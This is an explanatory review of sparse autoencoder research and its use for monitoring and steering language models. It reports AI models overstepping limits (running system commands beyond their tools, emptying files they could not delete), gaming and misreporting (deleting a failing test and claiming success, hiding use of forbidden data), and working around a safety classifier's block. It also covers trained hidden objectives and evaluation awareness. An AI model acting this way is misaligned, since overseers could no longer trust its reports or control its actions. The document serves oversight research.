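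The editing scores should also be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing, which is about 0.5. RAVEL averages two results, whether the targeted fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, and a do-nothing edit fails at the first and succeeds at the second. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. At that layer, and at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, all versions scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the baselines matched trained SAEs that could barely edit anything. In the table above, the trained SAE beats a do-nothing edit by 0.22, the frozen encoder by 0.14 and the frozen decoder by 0.05.

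Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests are also evidence that the frozen SAEs don't fully match the trained ones. Across three layers and two designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the SAEs were equal.

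The experiments show that an SAE can get respectable scores while much of it stays random, so a developer can't cite those scores alone as proof that a dictionary contains the model's concepts. Trained features may still be better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately.

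#### Whether ordinary SAEs also stay near their starts

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that normal training resembles the soft-frozen version. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. If the directions stayed there, the features from normal training would be mostly random too.

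The repeat runs are evidence that many features move far from their random starting directions. Suppose two features from different runs each keep a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starts, and their remaining components, of size 0.6, point toward the same concept. Their cosine with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the 0.7 needed for a match. Features that recur across runs must therefore have moved much further from their starts. Matching soft-frozen SAEs from different seeds would test this reasoning. If it is right, very few of their features should recur.

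This argument works only if the runs start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Agreement between two Gemma Scope SAEs could come partly from the shared seed, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

### Readable features from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, replaced all except the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), or used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained model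 but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions. In the main test, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks show where the feature fires. For the largest Pythia model, SAEs on the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer for the smallest models. This fits earlier results from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer models from random ones using automated interpretability.

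The random models gave readable features probably because the same word enters the model as the same vector each time, and random layers don't destroy that pattern. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on one word, which is easy to describe. The description is accurate, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

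H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v)

where π(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v, counted over the texts that activate it most. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy was also high in the control, where features had no consistent meaning, so high entropy is useful evidence only for a feature that also has a good description.

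Training an SAE several times and checking which features recur separates trained from random models more clearly than automated interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, but interpretability scores could still be high. A developer could therefore use stability to catch a failure that readable feature descriptions would hide.

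Automated interpretability also overlooks cases where a feature should fire but doesn't, because the test starts from the feature's own activations. Korznikov and colleagues' version uses 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. Suppose 1% of texts involve deception and a "deception" feature fires on only half of them. The 50 texts on which it doesn't fire would then contain about 0.25 missed cases on average, so the feature could score almost perfectly while missing half of all deception. Random texts also rarely include non-deceptive texts that resemble deception, such as an honest report about a fraud, so a feature that only detects the topic would pass.

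## Using features to detect misbehaviour

A developer who has trained an SAE can run it on a model's transcripts and flag those in which a feature such as "deception" activates strongly. Anthropic did this while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, and the flags led its researchers to real misbehaviour. But SAE features may not have been the best way to find it. In controlled tests, linear probes usually detect known kinds of misbehaviour at least as well, and newer methods compete with SAEs at finding problems that nobody thought to look for.

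Developers increasingly need to monitor models' internals, because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalizing its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss more of what such a model is doing.

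### How Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the method. The researchers trained one SAE on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The monitoring then had five steps:

1. The researchers listed concepts to look for, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress.
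2. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are similar texts with and without the concept, and the researchers used them to identify matching SAE features. They added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.
3. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature anywhere in each transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
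5. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most concerning of the rest by hand.

The card gives three of the many examples this surfaced. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired during a web-browser task, when the model decided its tools were not enough and found a way to run system commands instead. In the third example, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired as it considered this plan.

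Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring revealed, so the flags had practical value. But the card's section on model internals gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell what share of the bad episodes the pipeline missed. Measuring recall would require transcripts in which people or other monitors had already found misbehaviour. Anthropic had at least some candidate transcripts, because the card also includes an analysis of internal coding sessions in which the model took destructive actions.

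The way the pipeline sets its threshold also limits what it can catch. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, however common the behaviour is. A feature for something that happens in 5% of transcripts would catch at most about a fifth of the cases. Long transcripts also tend to have higher maximum activations because they contain more tokens, so the pipeline will flag them more often unless the calibration transcripts are of similar length.

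Taking the maximum does have an advantage, since a single suspicious token is enough to raise a flag. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, tried SAEs that work on averages over a whole turn, because long transcripts are hard to study when every token has its own features. An average is easier to read but can dilute a brief signal. A feature that fires at strength 10 on only one token out of 500 has an average activation of 0.02.

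The SAE came from one snapshot of a model that was still changing. Anthropic found that individual features' effects on behaviour often changed during post-training, so the flags' error rates at that snapshot may not hold later. However, the flags are more trustworthy because Anthropic never used the feature activations as a direct training signal. If it had, the model might have learned to misbehave without activating the features.

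### What a label adds and what silence means

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name can imply more than the feature detects. In one Mythos Preview session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to work around it by leaving a place in the script for the user to add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these.

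Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. The feature labels alone might suggest such a belief. However, Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a copy of the language model trained to describe a single activation in words, and its descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. The features were therefore a good reason to look at the transcript, but only weak evidence of intent.

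The same caution applies to the guilt feature. Anthropic suggests that the model represented emptying the files as morally wrong, but the feature might respond to any plan that gets round a restriction. A developer could check by giving the model the same task with explicit permission to empty the files. If the feature still fired, "guilt" would be a poor label for what it detects in coding tasks. The card's steering results also suggest that features for rule-breaking actions combine the action with a negative connotation.

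A feature that does not fire is even harder to interpret. In one session, the researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Features for cheating fired once the answer appeared, but no concerning features fired while the model was writing the query. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the query was an accident.

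In another session, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired, but no feature for awareness of a grader did, even though the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens. Here Anthropic suspects a limitation of the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the relevant feature.

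Either interpretation could be right, and the SAE's cheating features would be inactive under both. To infer from this that the query was an accident, a developer would need to know that those features fire when the model writes such a query on purpose. Staged examples of deliberate cheating could establish that.

The list of concepts for the SAE monitoring included awareness of being evaluated, but the rates in the card come from other tools, so they don't show how well SAE features detect it. In simulated audits, Anthropic used the verbalizer and a check of the model's written output, and found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, the rate was roughly 0.3%. Anthropic also built a probe from the difference between average activations on contrastive prompts, but it was noisy and agreed only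 weakly with the verbalizer.

### Linear probes on known kinds of misbehaviour

The contrastive pairs that Anthropic used to choose features are labelled data, so one could also use them to train a linear probe directly on the activations. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't add information that the activations lack. They can help only by making the right distinction easier to learn.

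Suppose that every deceptive text in a small training set is about money and none of the honest ones are. A probe trained on raw activations may learn a mixture of deception and money, because either one separates the training texts equally well. If the dictionary has one feature that tracks only deception and another that tracks only money, a person could read the feature labels and exclude the money feature. A classifier limited to a few features might also select the deception feature without this help, although the training data doesn't favour it over the money feature.

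In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for an advantage of this kind. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, which suggests that the gap came partly from a mismatch between the SAE's training text and the conversations it had to monitor. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result.

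In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested conditions in which an SAE should help a classifier: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. In every condition, logistic regression on the activations did better than SAE-based classifiers on average across datasets. SAE features did better on some datasets, so the researchers also added SAE-based classifiers to a pool of other methods, but this brought no consistent gain. SAEs also seemed useful at first for spotting spurious correlations and bad labels, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same group describes a pattern of early gains from SAEs disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

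Anthropic's 2024 results were somewhat more favourable. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that bioweapons classifiers built on SAE features could be competitive with those built on raw activations, and had advantages in a few situations. The note still recommends considering raw activations where accuracy matters most, because features add a lot of complexity.

Harmful prompts are easier to detect than lies, because the evidence is usually in the text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares the two approaches on deception. The paper trains probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either the activations from one layer of Gemma-2-27B or the 131,072 features of a public SAE for that layer. It then tests the probes on four other kinds of lie.

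The table shows their results for logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing scores 0.5. Recall is measured at each probe's default threshold.

| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, SAE | Recall, activations | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
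| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

The probe on SAE features did about as badly as the probe on activations. On three of the four kinds of lie, neither was clearly better than guessing. On the fourth, both tended to score honest answers higher than lies. The SAE probe missed 89% of the lies about gender even though it could use every feature in the dictionary, so the problem is not just a badly chosen "deception" feature.

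Much of the difficulty is in generalising from one kind of lie to another. The researchers also asked the model afterwards whether its answer had been deceptive, and trained probes on the resulting activations with labels from each test set. These probes had AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.92, and the two representations again performed about equally. On a different model, training on a mixture of all three kinds of training lie was not the best choice for any test set.

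Moustafa and colleagues tested SAE features at only one layer and ran no significance tests, so the small differences in the table mean little. They also used an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma, and the Google DeepMind result suggests that one trained on chat data might do better.

### Whether probe comparisons test the right thing

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the Google DeepMind result implies about SAEs. He argues that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, because the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts may be false. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that the gap was large, which suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept or that the model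 has no single concept of harmful intent.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did something close to this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components instead of SAE features. They trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested it on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

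A language model described each of the 100 main components from its most and least activating examples and rated how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components, chosen without data from the test sets, raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on insider trading and from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. So descriptions can help a probe ignore misleading cues, although the gain on sandbagging was small and neither gain required an SAE.

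A commenter in Marks's thread also objected that these tests score a feature against a human definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. A feature that captured the model's concept would score lower on the benchmark but might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request. Predicting behaviour is arguably closer to the purpose of a misbehaviour monitor than matching human labels.

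Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. To train a probe, a developer must name the concept in advance, whereas an SAE produces a list of features to look through.

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unanticipated problems. He thinks most of it comes from cases where the developer knows what to look for but has no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes is correct or the answer it expects the user to believe is correct. If the two always coincide in the available data, a probe trained on that data can't distinguish them, but an SAE might have a feature for each.

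In Marks's best example, which is close to the spurious correlation test in SAEBench, researchers removed a classifier's reliance on gender without any examples that separated gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

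Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview falls between these uses. The researchers chose most of the concepts in advance and had contrastive data for them, the conditions in which probes are strongest. But they did not have to predict that the model would search for scoring files or erase the contents of files it could not delete. Training probes on the same contrastive pairs and running them on the same transcripts would show whether the SAE features made a difference.

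### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Researchers can directly test whether auditors can discover hidden misbehaviour by giving a model a secret goal and asking them to find it. In one experiment, researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They wrote synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. After training on these documents, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

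In an earlier exercise, four teams of human auditors investigated a model without being told its hidden objective, and three identified it, according to MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. They used SAEs, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. Their success does not show that the SAE was necessary because, as Marks acknowledges, a simple semantic search of the training data (which finds text by meaning) was a good baseline.

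Later experiments with AI agents as auditors show the differences between the tools more clearly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds on work in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the incriminating documents.

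Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic data only and gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any configuration, with or without access to the training data. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, so an agent could find the biases and still miss the connection.

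This only weakly supports using SAEs as a discovery tool, at least when the dictionary's training data lacks the key concept. A developer auditing its own model could include the model's training data and would probably get a better dictionary. But it could also search that data directly, and agents whose only tool was a search of the pretraining documents often found the invented study almost immediately. An SAE would be most valuable where the training data is missing or too large to search well, or where the model infers its goal from many documents, none of which states it. The SAE did not help in the experiment with generic data, which is closest to the first of these cases.

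Finding the relevant features is easier with two versions of a model to compare. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI looks for the features whose activations change most between a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. The change in activation narrows the search, so researchers don't have to guess the relevant concept. The method requires a trusted earlier version of the model, and it can miss a change for which the dictionary has no feature.

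### Individual neurons as detectors

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. In November 2026, two groups argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests. Both studied neurons in MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, much as an SAE feature adds its decoder direction to a reconstruction.

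Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two things that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

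This makes the neuron's effect easier to explain, but a monitor depends on when a neuron fires, and one that fires on both password crackers and Gospels would be a poor detector of hacking. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore tested detection directly. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a concept, using each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most and what it adds to the model's output. Neither method needed labelled examples.

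The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes also outperformed SAE features in most of the comparisons above. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, again by comparing each model with its original version.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested how well they could describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have a single main function. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised next-token loss by only 2.9%, so the few strong activations that remain account for most of the model's performance at predicting text. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether that neuron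 would fire on a passage.

That figure comes from comparisons with random text. Like automated interpretability scores for SAE features, it therefore gives little information about near misses or about examples of the concept that the neuron fails to activate on.

Neurons avoid several of the problems with dictionaries. They are part of the language model, so they don't vary between SAE training runs, and there is no width or L0 to choose. If they detect misbehaviour about as well as SAE features, training a dictionary for that purpose is hard to justify. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make a similar case for using neurons to trace a model's computations. They found MLP neurons as sparse as SAE features for that purpose.

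Monitoring neurons can still miss misbehaviour, because a concept can be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If deception is spread out in the same way, one inactive neuron would be no better evidence of honesty than one inactive SAE feature.

### Descriptions in place of features

The verbalizer in the Mythos Preview card is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA compresses an activation into a short text description instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, turns it back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an explained variance of 0.6–0.8.

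That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and they penalized large departures from that style. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

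An NLA's description can combine ideas freely, so it isn't limited to concepts that have their own feature. In the hidden-objective audit, agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Descriptions of the model's activations labelled its behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Noqta, a technology site, gives the success rate as 12–15%, compared with under 3% for the other methods, so most audits failed even with an NLA.

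The comparison with the SAE also isn't quite even. Both tools were trained on the same kind of generic data, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, which had already learned about the Oxford study. The NLA could have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation it was describing. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may not care which source it used, but the source matters for a claim that the model was considering reward-model bias at a particular token. Results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models at all.

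Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can detect evaluation awareness by changing how likely a model was to suspect a test. Descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation more often in test scenarios than in real use. Making the tests more realistic did not increase these mentions and sometimes reduced them. The measure flagged two ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

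The measure also missed cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even tokens next to the open statements often had descriptions that didn't mention a test. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

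The other main weakness of NLA descriptions is that they often contain verifiably false details about the input, such as a mention of a king who does not appear in a text about his dynasty. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, because a claim about an unspoken motive can't be checked in the same way.

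SAE features can help detect misbehaviour by providing a separate test of hypotheses drawn from NLA descriptions. In one test, researchers made a tool return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then used SAE features to trace what had influenced the reply. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's result.

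Compute also limits where developers can use NLAs. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token during training, or even on all of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need little enough compute to run far more widely. A developer could use them to choose which transcripts and tokens an NLA describes, but would then never run the NLA on an episode that the SAE or probe had missed.

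## Using features to change a model's behaviour

A developer can also use an SAE to change a model's behaviour, for example by suppressing a "deception" feature while the model answers. In the broadest comparison so far, steering with single features worked much less well than prompting, although choosing the features carefully improves the results. The usual measures of SAE quality are little help in predicting which interventions will work. An intervention can also have the opposite of its expected effect. For example, amplifying a feature for unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview made the model refuse an unsafe action.

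### Three ways to edit an activation

Ablating a feature removes its contribution from the activation x. Clamping it sets its activation f_i to a chosen value α, whatever the value was before. The third edit adds the feature's decoder direction d_i with a fixed strength λ, usually at every token:

ablate: x′ = x − f_i d_i

clamp: x′ = x + (α − f_i) d_i

add: x′ = x + λ d_i

Ablating is therefore the same as clamping to zero. Adding doesn't require the encoder, because the edit doesn't depend on f_i. In the toy example with one active feature, x was (1, 2) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) fired at 2.2. The edits give:

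| Edit | New activation |
|---|---|
| Ablate d₃ | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Clamp d₃ to 5 | (2.68, 4.24) |
| Add 5 × d₃ | (4, 6) |

All three edits leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the steps for clamping, following Templeton and colleagues. They compute the error e = x − x̂, change the one feature activation, decode the result and add e back. The new activation is x̂ + (α − f_i) d_i + (x − x̂), where x̂ cancels to leave the formula above. Dropping the error would add the damage from an imperfect reconstruction to the intended edit.

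Keeping the reconstruction error can prevent an ablation from fully removing a concept. Any part of "deception" that the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in the activation after the ablation, as does any part that other features carry. The "deception" feature may therefore have been relevant even if the model still deceives.

### Features against prompts and difference vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

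The simplest rival was a difference vector, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The researchers also tested how well most methods detect the concepts:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
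| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features, and its lead was larger on the larger model. But prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is also the wrong baseline for some safety uses. A developer who wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test can't find out by telling the model there is no test.

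Poor labels explain part of the SAE result. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues note that these descriptions are often about particular tokens and miss broader ideas. If a description was wrong, the feature was tested on its ability to steer the model toward a concept that the feature didn't represent.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched SAE features to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They filtered out features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had on the same model in AxBench (roughly 0.6). They still did worse than prompting. SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally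 well.

This shows that some features steer well, but not that a developer will find one for a given concept. AxBench started from a random sample of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their dictionary matched best. Their tags were also easier targets, since prompting did better on them too. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

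Other methods steer with many features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports success rates on Gemma-2-2B for sets of 100 to 1,500 features. A developer can't easily check that many labels, so steering with them loses much of the transparency that makes SAE features attractive.

### A direction can detect a concept without driving behaviour

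In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Using labelled texts to choose the SAE features made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, (c + n, n), where c is the strength of a concept and n is unrelated variation. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, which recovers c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first entry, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along the detector's direction also lowers the second entry, which the concept leaves unchanged, and this may affect later layers. A difference vector avoids this problem if n has the same average in both groups of texts. For the same reason, researchers usually steer with a feature's decoder direction rather than its encoder direction.

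Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the distinction on a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE by the dot product of each decoder direction with the probe's direction, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The gradient estimates how much a small change in a feature would affect the answer.

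The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Averaged over five repeats, ablating the features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer in 10.5% of cases. Ablating an equal number that ranked high only for the probe reversed it in 5.9%, and ablating an equal number of random features reversed it in 1.0%. Ablating a larger set of 54 features from both lists reversed it in 27%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's own output, so they affected the detector more than the model.

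The larger effect of the features on both lists is unsurprising, because the researchers chose them partly by their estimated effect on the same answer. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for probe-only features. Features chosen by both how strongly they fire and how well they align with the probe reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by alignment alone.

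In one test, ablating the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", but did not improve accuracy or make the model honest. The features seem to have carried evidence for answering "True", whether or not that was correct. A developer who counted only changed answers might have mistaken this result for control over deception.

### Editing a circuit that researchers already understand

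AxBench can't show whether a feature failed because the dictionary was poor or because the model has no such concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) avoided this problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by studying a task for which earlier research had identified the model's method. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The attention heads involved use the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and the order of the names.

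The researchers built supervised features for each of these attributes. For "Mary" as the recipient, the feature is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Alex, they subtracted the Mary feature and added the Alex feature. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a prompt that contains Alex.

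The SAEs could also be used to remove one feature and add another. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised features, but gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly) and TopK SAEs were competitive with them. A control SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than the trained SAEs. This result was clearer than the RAVEL scores for partly random dictionaries.

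Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit replaced. Without this check, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass without having separated the attributes. Every edit would succeed because it overwrote the whole activation.

The successful SAEs had advantages that a safety team would lack. The researchers trained them on the task's own prompts and set the TopK SAE to three active features, the number of attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse at editing than ReLU SAEs trained on the task. They also did worse when the researchers tested whether the reconstruction error contained useful information. The researchers replaced each activation with the average activation plus the SAE's error. If the error held nothing useful, the model should have done as badly as with the average alone. The general SAEs'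 poor results suggest that their errors still carried information about the task, so ablating their features could leave some of it behind.

### Did the quality figures predict refusal?

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusing harmful requests and published quality figures for their SAEs. They wrote 900 requests that hide a harmful aim inside a plausible task, such as a question about laundering money through a film's crowdfunding campaign. They revised the requests until Qwen3.5-4B-Base answered most of them, so the model's high rate of harmful answers before steering is partly a result of these revisions.

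Their method, REINS, does two things. For each request, it zeroes 12 features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write. It also strengthens two features associated with refusals over the first eight tokens of the answer. The researchers compared it with three earlier methods, which they adapted to the same SAEs:

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|
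| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Zeroing random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% |

The remaining answers were harmless but were not refusals. The column for unusable output is essential because, on another set of harmful requests, CorrSteer-A reduced harmful answers to zero only by making every answer unusable.

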